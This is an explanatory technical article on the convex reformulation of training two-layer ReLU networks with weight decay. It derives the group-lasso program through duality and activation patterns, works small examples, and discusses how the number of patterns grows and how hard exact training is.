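# Convex training of two-layer ReLU networks, and whether global optimality matters for the networks in use

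## Two-layer ReLU networks, their training objective, and the case for global optimality

A two-layer ReLU network, one of the simplest neural networks, has a single layer of hidden units. Each unit applies a linear function to the input and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Training the network means choosing weights that bring its outputs close to known targets on a set of examples. This optimisation problem is non-convex, so a method that improves the weights step by step can stop at weights that are not the best. In 2020 Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen, at Stanford University, proved that with a standard penalty on the size of the weights, and with enough hidden units, the problem has the same optimal value as a convex program, a kind of problem that solvers handle reliably. Some researchers see this as a better way to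 train networks, but whether it is depends on further claims about computation, accuracy and deeper networks.

### The network and its training objective

The training data consist of n points x₁, …, xₙ, each a vector of d numbers, with a target yᵢ for each point. Stacking the points as rows gives the data matrix X, of size n × d. Its rank r is the number of linearly independent columns, which is at most the smaller of n and d. A network with m hidden units computes

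f(x) = Σⱼ max(0, x·uⱼ) αⱼ,

where the sum runs over the m units, the vectors uⱼ are the first-layer weights and the numbers αⱼ are the second-layer weights. The function max(0, t) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When x·uⱼ is positive, unit j is on and passes that value forward; otherwise the unit is off and contributes nothing. A constant term needs no extra notation, because one can append a 1 to every input.

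The training objective has two parts:

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²).

The first term is the squared loss, which measures the misfit on the n training points. The second is weight decay, which penalizes large weights with strength β > 0. A global optimum is a setting of the weights at which the sum of both terms takes its lowest value. The optimality gap of a trained network is its training objective minus that lowest value.

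Practitioners look for good weights by gradient training. They start from random weights. Then, many thousands of times, they compute the gradient of the objective (the direction of steepest increase) and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of training points at each step. Adam, a popular variant, also adapts each weight's step size using that weight's past gradients.

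### Why convexity matters

A function g is convex if, for any two points v and w and any θ between 0 and 1,

g(θv + (1 − θ)w) ≤ θ g(v) + (1 − θ) g(w).

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex optimization problem is to minimize a convex function over a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. All other optimization problems are non-convex.

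A local minimum is a point that no nearby point improves on. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global one. El Ghaoui's *Local and global optima in convex optimization* gives the proof. Let w be a local minimum of the objective g, and let v be any other permitted point. Because g is convex, moving a fraction θ of the way from w to v changes g by at most θ(g(v) − g(w)). For small θ the change cannot be negative, since w is a local minimum, so g(v) ≥ g(w).

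Gradient training stops at stationary points, where the gradient, or a suitable generalisation of it at a kink of the ReLU, is zero. In an unconstrained convex problem, every stationary point is a global optimum. In a non-convex problem, a stationary point may also be a poor local minimum or a saddle, from which the objective falls in some directions and rises in others. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, uses neural network training as its example of a local method. Such methods handle large problems, but unlike solvers for convex problems, they need a starting guess and often some tuning. They also "provide no information about how suboptimal the point found is".

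The training objective of a two-layer ReLU network is non-convex for two separate reasons. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, a 2024 explanatory article from ICLR Blogposts, uses tiny examples to isolate each one.

One reason is the ReLU. The function max(0, t) is convex by itself, but the squared loss falls as the output rises towards its target, so the ReLU's upward bend becomes a downward bend in the loss. Take a single unit with one weight w, no second layer and no weight decay, and two training points, x = −1 with target 1 and x = 1 with target 0.5. When w is positive, the unit is active only at x = 1. The best positive choice, w = 0.5, fits that point exactly and leaves a loss of 1 from the other. When w is negative, the unit is active only at x = −1, and the best choice, w = −1, leaves a loss of 0.25. Between these two minima, at w = 0, the loss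 is 1.25. Gradient descent with small steps from a positive start therefore ends at a loss four times the optimum, and other targets can make the difference arbitrarily large.

A second unit makes a perfect fit possible but doesn't guarantee it. With targets 1 and 2 at x = −1 and x = 1, and both second-layer weights fixed at 1, training can end at a loss of 0 if the units fit different points, 1 if both fit x = 1, or 4 if both fit x = −1. From either of the bad outcomes, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases. If both units fit x = 1, one unit's weight can shrink to zero while the other's grows to compensate, which leaves the loss unchanged. The first weight can then change sign, so that its unit starts to fit x = −1 and the loss falls. But the gradient is zero along the flat part of this path, so gradient descent doesn't follow it.

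The other source of non-convexity is the product of the two layers' weights. The function (ab − 1)², for example, contains no ReLU but is still not convex, because it equals 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). The origin is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero. This non-convexity is mild because a simple substitution removes it, which is not true of the non-convexity caused by the ReLU. Replacing ab with a single variable z gives the convex function (z − 1)², and any z can be converted back into a pair of weights.

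### Two tools: group lasso and duality

The convex program of 2020 is a form of group lasso, a method from statistics that Yuan and Lin (2006) developed in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*. They wanted a regression that keeps or drops whole groups of coefficients together, for instance all the columns that encode one categorical variable. With the columns split into blocks A₁, …, A_G and the coefficients into matching blocks z₁, …, z_G, group lasso minimises

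½ ‖Σ_g A_g z_g − y‖² + β Σ_g ‖z_g‖.

The penalty uses the length of each block, not its square, and this is why some blocks vanish. A squared length costs almost nothing near zero, so a penalty of that kind shrinks coefficients without removing them. A plain length costs β per unit from the start, and a block earns a place only if it improves the fit faster than that. When the columns within a block are orthonormal, the trade-off has an explicit solution. Let s_g be the vector of inner products between the columns of block g and the part of y that the other blocks leave unexplained. Then, with equal penalties on all blocks,

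z_g = max(0, 1 − β/‖s_g‖) s_g,

so the block is exactly zero whenever ‖s_g‖ ≤ β. If every block holds a single coefficient, the penalty becomes the sum of absolute values, or ℓ1 norm, and group lasso becomes the ordinary lasso.

Lagrangian duality gives lower bounds on a minimum. Suppose we want to minimise g₀(w) subject to constraints gᵢ(w) ≤ 0. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Duality* defines the Lagrangian as g₀(w) + Σᵢ λᵢ gᵢ(w), where the weights λᵢ are called multipliers. If the multipliers are non-negative, the added terms are zero or negative at every w that satisfies the constraints. Minimising the Lagrangian over all w, including those that violate the constraints, therefore gives a lower bound on the true minimum. The dual problem is to choose the non-negative multipliers that make this bound as large as possible.

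For example, the minimum of w² subject to w ≥ 1 is 1. The Lagrangian is w² + λ(1 − w), and its minimum over w is λ − λ²/4. Setting λ = 1 proves that the constrained minimum is at least 0.75, and λ = 2 gives the exact value, 1.

The bound holds for any problem, convex or not, and this property is called weak duality. In lecture notes for a machine-learning course, Rosenberg (2015) calls the difference between the true minimum and the best lower bound the duality gap, and notes that it is often zero for convex problems, which is called strong duality. Weak duality alone is useful in network training because the dual problem gives a dual bound, a number that the training objective cannot fall below. The difference between the objective at any given weights and this bound limits how far that objective can be above the minimum, whatever method produced the weights.

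### Convex views of network training before 2020

The idea that network training can be posed as a convex problem is older than the 2020 theorem. In *Convex Neural Networks* (2005), Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues proposed a network that contains every possible hidden unit. Its first-layer weights need no training because every choice of them is already present. Only the output weights are trained, and any convex loss is convex in these weights. An ℓ1 penalty sets most of these weights to zero, and for the hinge loss, a common classification loss, Bengio and colleagues proved that some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 units.

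Their algorithm builds such a network one unit at a time. In each round it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in the prediction at each training point, and searches for the hidden unit whose outputs correlate most strongly with those responses. If even the best unit's correlation is below the penalty coefficient, no addition can lower the objective and the current network is globally optimal. Otherwise the algorithm adds the unit, refits all the output weights and repeats. Bengio and colleagues considered units with a smooth S-shaped response (the tanh function) and units that output only +1 or −1. For the second kind, the search amounts to finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error, which is NP-hard as the dimension d grows, meaning that no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP. They gave an exact method for two-dimensional inputs that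 takes on the order of n³ steps. In higher dimensions they used approximations, which don't guarantee a global optimum.

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, carried the approach over to ReLU units and to a continuum of them. His network is an integral over all unit weight vectors, and the penalty is the total variation of the output weights, the continuous counterpart of the ℓ1 norm. With n training points some optimal solution again needs only finitely many units, at most n, but nothing reveals in advance which ones. Bach therefore also adds units step by step, using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, whose error after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t if the loss is smooth. Each step has to find the vector v of length at most 1 that maximises

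|Σᵢ gᵢ max(0, v·xᵢ)|,

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss at training point i. This too is a non-convex problem and NP-hard, even for an answer within a constant factor of the best. Bach tried convex relaxations, found none strong enough for his purpose, and left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm with good statistical guarantees exists.

In 2017, Haeffele and Vidal instead treated the network's n outputs on the training data as the unknowns, as Zeger and Pilanci (2026) describe in their tutorial *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*. The resulting problem is convex and finite, but its penalty is the smallest weight penalty that can produce the given outputs, and for ReLU networks that penalty has no explicit formula that a solver could use. Each of these formulations leaves the hard part of training in either a search or a penalty. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*,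 Pilanci and Ergen (2020) removed this difficulty with an explicit convex program that has finitely many variables and requires no non-convex search for new units.

### The argument for global optimality

An equality between two optimal values is a mathematical fact about a small class of networks. To turn it into a reason for training networks differently takes an argument with four premises:

1. The global optimum can be computed.
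2. Gradient training misses it by a margin that matters.
3. A lower training objective gives a better or more reliable model.
4. What holds for two-layer networks holds for the networks in use.

Zeger and Pilanci's tutorial contains a version of each. On computation, it presents the convex reformulation as a way to "efficiently find globally optimal solutions". The computational premise concerns data sets of realistic size, so the existence of a finite program is not enough to establish it. The premise can also be read more weakly, as requiring only that a solver get close to the optimum and that a dual bound certify how close.

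Zeger and Pilanci write that SGD "can get stuck in local minima", and the two-point examples above show that this is possible. How often it happens in networks with hundreds of units, and how much worse the result is, are empirical questions. Bengio and colleagues had started from an opposing conjecture, which they neither proved nor refuted, that a network with many hidden units ends up with about the same error whatever its random starting weights. They reasoned that with so many units, at least one would probably still offer a way to reduce the error.

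The third premise links training to performance on new data. Bach bounds a model's excess error on such data by the sum of three terms. Approximation error arises because the permitted networks may not contain the best predictor, estimation error because n examples represent the world imperfectly, and optimisation error because training stopped short of the minimum. A global optimum removes only the optimisation error, so the benefit depends on how large that term was relative to the others. Zeger and Pilanci claim that convex training improves predictions on new data. They also claim that it is more reliable, since a convex solver offers guarantees of optimality, a principled rule for when to stop, and results that do not vary with the random start. They consider these features critical in applications such as the control of autonomous vehicles, power grids and healthcare monitoring.

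The fourth premise extends the conclusion beyond networks with one hidden layer. According to Zeger and Pilanci, convex formulations also exist for certain deeper networks, for the convolutional networks common in image processing, and for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The argument applies to those models only if the first three premises also hold for the architecture, penalty and amount of data that practitioners use.

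## The equivalent convex program, derived step by step

Pilanci and Ergen encounter the same non-convex search for hidden units that Bengio and colleagues and Bach faced, but split it into finitely many convex pieces. They first derive a lower bound on the training objective and turn the best such bound into a finite convex program. They then build a network whose objective equals the bound.

### Weight decay becomes an ℓ1 penalty

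Multiply a unit's first-layer weights u by a positive number γ and divide its second-layer weight α by γ. Because max(0, γt) = γ max(0, t), the unit's contribution to the output stays the same for every input. The weight decay does change. For any two numbers, ½(a² + b²) is at least ab, with equality only when a = b, so

(β/2)(‖u‖² + α²) ≥ β ‖u‖ |α|.

Rescaling does not change the right-hand side, and choosing γ = √(|α|/‖u‖) lowers the left-hand side until the two sides are equal, because it gives the unit's weights in the two layers the same norm. At a global optimum every unit is already balanced like this, since otherwise rescaling it would lower the objective.

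The penalty on a balanced network is therefore β times the sum of the products ‖uⱼ‖ |αⱼ|. A second rescaling gives every uⱼ length 1 and lets αⱼ carry the whole product. The training problem is now to minimise

½ ‖Σⱼ max(0, Xuⱼ) αⱼ − y‖² + β Σⱼ |αⱼ|, with ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1 for every unit,

where max(0, Xuⱼ) is the vector of unit j's outputs on the n training points. Pilanci and Ergen allow lengths below 1 because this makes no difference to the optimum: a unit with a shorter uⱼ could lengthen it and shrink αⱼ, which gives the same output at a lower penalty.

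The change from a sum of squares to an ℓ1 penalty depends on penalising both layers. If weight decay applied only to the αⱼ, and nothing limited the uⱼ, one could keep lengthening the uⱼ and shrinking the αⱼ, driving the penalty towards zero without changing the network's outputs.

### A lower bound with infinitely many constraints

Write f for the vector of the network's outputs on the training points. The equation f = Σⱼ max(0, Xuⱼ) αⱼ is a set of n constraints, one per training point, and each gets a multiplier. Multipliers for equality constraints may have either sign. With the multipliers collected in a vector λ, the Lagrangian is

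½ ‖f − y‖² + β Σⱼ |αⱼ| + λ·(f − Σⱼ max(0, Xuⱼ) αⱼ).

The terms that contain f are smallest at f = y − λ, where they add up to λ·y − ½‖λ‖². Each output weight αⱼ appears only in β|αⱼ| − αⱼ λ·max(0, Xuⱼ), which has a minimum of zero if |λ·max(0, Xuⱼ)| ≤ β. Otherwise, a large enough αⱼ of the right sign makes this expression arbitrarily negative, so the bound is useless.

The bound must hold whatever first-layer weights the network has, so the condition has to hold for every possible unit. The dual problem is to maximise

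λ·y − ½‖λ‖², subject to |λ·max(0, Xu)| ≤ β for every u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

Every λ that satisfies these constraints gives a dual bound for networks of any width. The problem is convex and has only n variables, but it has infinitely many constraints, one for each vector u in a ball.

At the optimum, λ equals y − f, the vector of residuals, which are the differences between the targets and the network's outputs. The inner product of the residuals with a unit's outputs measures how much that unit could still improve the fit. The constraints require this inner product to be at most β in absolute value for every unit of length 1, whether or not it is in the network. Bengio and colleagues' algorithm uses essentially the same test to decide when to stop.

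### Activation patterns make the constraints finite

A unit with weights u is on at a training point x when x·u ≥ 0. Its activation pattern D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each training point where the unit is on and a 0 for each of the others. There are infinitely many weight vectors, but only finitely many patterns, D₁, …, D_P, for a given training set.

Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, give an example with three training points, (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). Three points have eight on/off combinations, but a unit without a constant term can produce only four. It can be on at all three points, at the first two, at the third alone, or at none. The points (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie in the same direction from the origin, so such a unit is on at both or at neither. A unit with a constant term can separate them. With weights (1, 1) and constant −5, its value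 before the ReLU is −1 at (2, 2), 1 at (3, 3) and −4 at (1, 0), so it is on at (3, 3) alone.

The weight vectors that are compatible with pattern D_i are those for which

(2D_i − I)Xu ≥ 0.

The matrix 2D_i − I has 1 on its diagonal where the unit is on and −1 where it is off. The inequality therefore requires x·u ≥ 0 at points where the unit is on and x·u ≤ 0 at points where it is off. The vectors u that satisfy it form a convex cone K_i, because adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another vector in K_i. The P cones cover the space of weight vectors and overlap only at their boundaries.

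Within a single cone the ReLU is no longer a source of non-convexity, because there max(0, Xu) = D_iXu, which is linear in u. The infinite family of dual constraints can therefore be sorted by cone. For each pattern, and for each of the two signs inside the absolute value, it is enough that the largest value of ±λ·D_iXu over all u in K_i with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 is no more than β. This leaves 2P constraints, each with a maximum that is easy to compute, since it maximises a linear function over a convex set. Duality, applied to that small problem, even removes the maximum. The constraint with the plus sign holds exactly when some vector μ of n non-negative numbers satisfies

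‖XᵀD_iλ + Xᵀ(2D_i − I)μ‖ ≤ β,

where Xᵀ is the transpose of X. The constraint with the minus sign has the same form, with −λ in place of λ and its own μ. The dual is now a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem for which solvers exist.

This step replaces one non-convex search with P convex ones, but the search still takes a lot of computation because P grows quickly with the rank of the data.

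### The dual of the dual is a group lasso

The finite dual yields a bound but no network. Taking its dual in turn recovers variables that correspond to hidden units.

Give the plus-sign constraint for pattern i a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 and the minus-sign constraint a multiplier sᵢ ≥ 0. The maximising vector u in cone K_i enters the Lagrangian only in the product tᵢu. Call this product vᵢ. It lies in the same cone, and its length is at most tᵢ. The minus-sign constraint gives a vector wᵢ in the same way. The Lagrangian becomes

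λ·(y − Σᵢ D_iX(vᵢ − wᵢ)) − ½‖λ‖² + β Σᵢ (tᵢ + sᵢ),

to be maximised over λ and minimised over everything else. The maximum over λ turns the first two terms into half the squared length of the bracket, which is the squared loss. The multipliers tᵢ and sᵢ shrink as far as they can, to ‖vᵢ‖ and ‖wᵢ‖. What remains is the full convex program:

minimise ½ ‖Σᵢ D_iX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to (2D_i − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2D_i − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for every pattern i.

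The convex program is a group lasso with extra constraints. Its blocks of columns are the matrices D_iX, which are copies of the data with the rows of the switched-off points set to zero. Each block appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, because a hidden unit can have a positive or a negative output weight.

Two standard results ensure that the finite dual and this program have the same optimal value. One is Slater's condition, under which a convex problem has no duality gap if some point satisfies the constraints with strict inequality. Here λ = 0 is such a point, provided that β is positive. The other is Sion's minimax theorem, which lets Pilanci and Ergen exchange the order of a maximum and a minimum.

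### The theorem and the map back to weights

So far the optimal value of the convex program is only a lower bound on the training objective. To show that a network attains it, Pilanci and Ergen convert each non-zero block of the solution into one hidden unit:

- a block vᵢ becomes a unit with u = vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and α = √‖vᵢ‖;
- a block wᵢ becomes a unit with u = wᵢ/√‖wᵢ‖ and α = −√‖wᵢ‖.

Since vᵢ lies in the cone K_i, its unit is active at exactly the points selected by D_i, except possibly where its output is zero. Its contribution on the training data is therefore max(0, Xu)α = D_iXvᵢ, and its weight decay is (β/2)(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖) = β‖vᵢ‖. Both match the convex program, so the network's objective equals the program's value, and no network can achieve a lower one.

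The theorem follows. Let the critical width m* be the number of non-zero blocks in an optimal solution of the convex program, or the smallest such number if there are several solutions. For every m ≥ m*, the network problem with m hidden units and the full convex program have the same optimal value, and the map above gives a globally optimal network. Any units beyond m* can have zero weights. (The factor ½ in the weight decay matters here. Zeger and Pilanci leave it out of the network problem in their tutorial but keep the same convex program, so their β has to be doubled in the convex program for the two values to agree.)

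Nobody knows m* before solving the convex program, but it is at most n + 1, where n is the number of training points. The fitted vector f is the total length of all the blocks times a weighted average of vectors of the form ±max(0, Xu) with ‖u‖ = 1. These vectors have n coordinates, so by Carathéodory's theorem the same average needs at most n + 1 of them. Replacing the original average with the shorter one changes neither the fit nor the penalty, so n + 1 hidden units always suffice. An optimal average also lies on the boundary of the set of all such averages, where n points are enough, which agrees with Bach's bound.

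### A worked example

Take two training points, x = −1 with target 1 and x = 1 with target 2, no constant term, and β = 0.1. A unit with a non-zero weight is on at only one of these points, so only two patterns matter:

- D₁ = diag(0, 1), on at x = 1, whose cone is u ≥ 0;
- D₂ = diag(1, 0), on at x = −1, whose cone is u ≤ 0.

Both targets are positive, so negative output weights cannot help and w₁ = w₂ = 0. The prediction at x = 1 is v₁ and the prediction at x = −1 is −v₂. The convex program is to minimise

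½(−v₂ − 1)² + ½(v₁ − 2)² + 0.1(|v₁| + |v₂|), with v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≤ 0.

The two variables don't interact, so each can be solved for separately. Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives v₁ − 2 + 0.1 = 0, so v₁ = 1.9, and the same calculation gives v₂ = −0.9. The penalty lowers each prediction to 0.1 below its target, giving 0.9 and 1.9. The loss is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28, so the optimum is 0.29. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves that the convex program has only one solution for one-dimensional inputs, so no other pair of values reaches 0.29.

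Mapping back gives a network with two hidden units. One has u = α = √1.9 ≈ 1.378. The other has u = −√0.9 ≈ −0.949 and α = √0.9 ≈ 0.949. The network's weight decay is 0.05 × (1.9 + 1.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.28, as expected.

The dual confirms the result without any reference to how the weights were found. The residuals are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, so λ = (0.1, 0.1). A unit with u = 1 has outputs (0, 1) on the two points, and a unit with u = −1 has outputs (1, 0). In both cases the inner product with λ is 0.1, exactly the permitted limit β, and shorter weights give less. So λ satisfies every constraint. The bound it gives is

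λ·y − ½‖λ‖² = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.29.

No network of any width can have an objective below 0.29 on these data, and this one reaches it.

In this example both constraints hold with equality and both units are present. Zeger and Pilanci point out that, in general, the tight constraints of the dual identify the units of the optimal network. If the target at x = −1 were 0.05 instead of 1, predicting zero there would leave a residual of 0.05, which is below the limit of 0.1, so the optimal network would have no unit for that point.

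### The same result without duality

The equivalence also has a more direct explanation, which Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020) develop in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Suppose that two balanced units have the same activation pattern D_i and that both have positive output weights. Let a = α₁u₁ and b = α₂u₂. On the training data the two units together contribute D_iXa + D_iXb = D_iX(a + b). The cone K_i is convex, so a + b lies in it too, and a single unit built from a + b makes the same contribution. By the triangle inequality,

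β‖a + b‖ ≤ β‖a‖ + β‖b‖,

so the merged unit never costs more than the pair. It costs strictly less unless a and b point in the same direction.

Suppose, for instance, that all training points have two positive coordinates, and take a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4). Both units are on at every training point. Merging them into (3, 4) leaves all the training predictions unchanged and cuts the penalty from 7β to 5β, but it can change predictions elsewhere. At the new point (1, −1), the separate units give 3 + 0 = 3, while the merged unit gives max(0, 3 − 4) = 0. The training objective depends only on the network's weights and its outputs on the training points, so this difference does not affect it.

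Merging units until no two share both a pattern and an output sign leaves at most 2P units, at most one for each block of the convex program. Every network therefore corresponds to a point of the convex program with an equal or lower objective. Mapping a point of the convex program back to network weights doesn't raise the objective either, so the two optimal values are equal once the network is wide enough.

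This route also describes all the optimal networks, whereas the 2020 theorem constructs only one. Wang and colleagues prove that, for m ≥ m*, every globally optimal network can be obtained from a solution of the convex program with at most m non-zero blocks by splitting units, which means replacing a unit with several smaller copies that point in the same direction. Their example uses the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), targets 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1. These data allow six patterns, but the solution has only one non-zero block, approximately (0.86, −0.79), which is on at the first and third points. Every optimal network with five units is therefore one unit split into at most five parts. Wang and colleagues trained a five-unit network by gradient descent twice, and both trials ended at such a split.

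Merging also makes it possible to leave out patterns. In *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) prove, again without duality, that a convex program using only a sample of the patterns has the same optimal value as the network problem under two conditions. The sample must contain all the patterns of some optimal network, and the network must have at least as many units as the program's solution has non-zero blocks. In the example of Wang and colleagues, one of the six patterns would be enough. However, we don't know which patterns an optimal network uses until we have found such a network.

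### What each assumption does

The derivation uses two properties of the ReLU. Scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number, which turns weight decay into an ℓ1 penalty. The function is also linear on each side of zero, which makes a unit's outputs linear in its weights within each cone. Ergen and Pilanci extend the theorem to every function that equals t for t ≥ 0 and κt for t < 0, where κ is a fixed number below ½. These functions include the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive κ, and the absolute value, which has κ = −1. The patterns then have κ in place of 0 on the diagonal. The limit of ½ keeps 2κ − 1 negative, so the same formula still describes the cones. A smooth unit such as tanh has neither property, so the search for the best unit doesn't break up into finitely many convex problems.

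The penalty on the length of each block comes from weight decay. With β = 0, merging still preserves the training predictions, so the convex program remains valid for wide networks, but it only fits the data and no longer favors solutions with few units. The optimal weights are then never unique because, as Wang and colleagues note, any rescaling between the layers gives another optimum.

A different penalty can break the equivalence. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, penalise an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Under this penalty, merging two units with the same pattern and sign may raise the objective. Yin and Lesage-Landry therefore allow several units per pattern and fix the patterns and output weights in advance, for example by copying them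 from a trained network. The resulting convex program is guaranteed to do no worse than the network it starts from, a much weaker guarantee than global optimality.

The width condition is needed because the convex program doesn't limit the number of units. In the two-point example, m* is 2. The best network with a single unit fits the point at x = 1 and outputs 0 at x = −1. Its objective is ½(1 + 0.01) + 0.19 = 0.695, more than twice the convex optimum of 0.29. Its residual at x = −1 is 1, ten times the limit β, so it violates the dual constraint for the missing unit, which would be active at x = −1. For networks narrower than m*, the convex program still gives a lower bound on the objective, but no network of that width attains it. Requiring that at most m blocks be non-zero would make the two problems equivalent again, but the program would no longer be convex.

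Pilanci and Ergen prove the theorem for any convex loss, including squared error and the logistic and hinge losses used in classification. Changing the loss changes only the dual objective, which is λ·y − ½‖λ‖² for squared error. The constraints, patterns, cones and map back to weights stay the same. With a non-convex loss, one could still merge units and write down the finite program, since merging does not change the predictions, but the program would no longer be convex.

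### The network as a sparse mixture of linear models

In the convex program, the difference zᵢ = vᵢ − wᵢ is a linear model that applies only to the training points in pattern D_i. The network's prediction at a training point is the sum of the outputs of the linear models whose patterns include that point. Pilanci and Ergen therefore describe ReLU networks as sparse mixtures of linear models, in which the group penalty sets most of the models to zero.

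Ergen and Pilanci's three-point example has three such models, since the pattern that is off at all three points contributes nothing. The model z₁ applies to all three points, z₂ to (2, 2) and (3, 3), and z₃ to (1, 0) alone. The prediction at (1, 0) is therefore (1, 0)·(z₁ + z₃). As in any group lasso, the targets and β determine which of the three models are nonzero.

The cone constraints distinguish this program from an ordinary group lasso. They affect the penalty on a linear model more than which models are possible. Mishkin and colleagues show that when a cone is full-dimensional, every vector is a difference of two vectors inside it, so any linear model can be assigned to that pattern. If the model lies in the cone, one unit can represent it, with a penalty of β‖zᵢ‖. If neither the model nor its negative lies in the cone, the network needs two units with opposite output signs, and the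 sum of their lengths exceeds ‖zᵢ‖. The extra penalty can be large when the cone is narrow. Without the cone constraints, the program would describe a gated ReLU network, in which fixed vectors determine when each unit is on.

A network with m hidden units uses at most m of the convex program's 2P blocks at a time. Ergen and Pilanci compare gradient training to an active-set method, which works with a small set of variables and updates that set as it runs. When training moves a unit's weights across the boundary of a cone, the unit switches from one block to another. A convex solver with all the blocks available doesn't need such moves to find a useful pattern.

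The mixture describes the network only at the training points. Units with the same activation pattern can differ in whether they are on at a new input, as the merged units did at (1, −1). Predicting on new data therefore requires converting the blocks back into weights and evaluating max(0, x·u)α for each unit.

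## How many activation patterns there are, and how hard exact training is

The full convex program has two blocks of variables for every activation pattern, so its size depends on how many patterns the training data allow. A solver can handle all the patterns when the data have two or three features, but there are far too many when the data are images.

### Counting the patterns

Each training point x defines a hyperplane through the origin in the space of first-layer weight vectors u, with x·u positive on one side and negative on the other. The hyperplanes from n points divide this space into regions, and two weight vectors in the same region have the same activation pattern. The number of patterns P is therefore the number of regions. Pilanci and Ergen point out that P depends on the rank r of the data and not on the dimension d, because any component of u orthogonal to the r-dimensional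 space that the points span has no effect on x·u.

To count the regions, add the hyperplanes one at a time. A new hyperplane cuts some of the existing regions in two and misses the rest. The earlier hyperplanes divide the new one into pieces, one for each region that it cuts, and these pieces are themselves the regions of an arrangement with one dimension fewer. If N(n, r) is the count for n hyperplanes in r dimensions, then

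N(n, r) = N(n − 1, r) + N(n − 1, r − 1).

A single hyperplane makes two regions, and working up from there gives the formula that Pilanci and Ergen take from Thomas Cover's work of 1965:

P = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{r−1} C(n − 1, k),

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. For r = 2 this is 2n, which matches the six patterns in the three-point example of Wang and colleagues. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any r of them are linearly independent. Otherwise it is only an upper bound. In Ergen and Pilanci's example two of the three points lie in the same direction, so their hyperplanes coincide and there are four patterns instead of six.

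Pilanci and Ergen also give a simpler upper bound, P ≤ 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r. For a fixed rank r, the count therefore grows no faster than a power of n, but the exponent is r. The table applies the exact formula to a few cases. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of images, with 50,000 for training, each with 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers.

| Training data | n | r | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
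| Points on a line, with a constant term | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Points in a plane, with a constant term | 100 | 3 | 9,902 |
| Points with ten features | 100 | 10 | 3.8 × 10¹² |
| Images with 100 features | 106 | 100 | 8 × 10³¹ |
| CIFAR-10, all pixels | 50,000 | 3,072 | a number of about 5,000 digits |

The first and fourth rows match the sizes of two data sets that Pilanci and Ergen used in experiments. They could solve the full program for the data set of five points, but had to use a small subset of the patterns for the one with 106 images.

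### What the count costs a solver

Standard interior-point solvers repeatedly solve a system of linear equations in all the variables, which takes time roughly proportional to the cube of their number. The full convex program has 2dP variables, and Pilanci and Ergen put the total cost at no more than the order of

d³ r³ (n/r)^{3r}.

For 100 points with ten features, this is 10³⁶ operations, leaving out constant factors. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 30 billion years. Storing one copy of the variables would take about 600 terabytes. The number of operations is polynomial in n when r is fixed, as stated in the title of Pilanci and Ergen's paper, but the polynomial has degree 3r. At r = 10, doubling the number of training points multiplies the number of operations by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

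Pilanci and Ergen suggest that r is small in convolutional networks, where each hidden unit is a filter applied to one small patch of an image at a time. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so r is at most 9 however large the image. They stack the patches of all the images as rows of one data matrix and apply the ordinary theorem. This covers a network with a separate target for each patch position, which they note is not the usual convolutional network.

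The filter lowers r but raises the number of rows. A 3 × 3 filter has 900 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, so the stacked matrix has 45 million rows, and with r = 9 the formula allows up to 8 × 10⁵⁶ patterns. A filter that covers all three colours has 27 weights, which raises the limit to a number with about 170 digits. Both limits are far smaller than a 5,000-digit number, but still far too large for the patterns to be enumerated.

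### Hardness results for networks of limited width

A better algorithm might avoid listing the patterns. Complexity theory gives limits on what any algorithm can do with the worst possible data, but most of its results on ReLU networks are about minimizing squared error with the number m of hidden units fixed and no weight decay, which is a different problem from the one the convex program solves.

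Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) prove in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that this problem is NP-hard even for a single ReLU, and even if one only wants an error within a large factor of the best. The difficulty comes from data that no single unit fits exactly. If a unit with output weight 1 does fit the data, it is easy to find because the constraints are linear: x·u must equal the target wherever the target is positive and be at most zero wherever the target is zero. With two or more units, the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists. The best error is then zero, and so is any multiple of it, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error within any fixed factor of the best unless P = NP.

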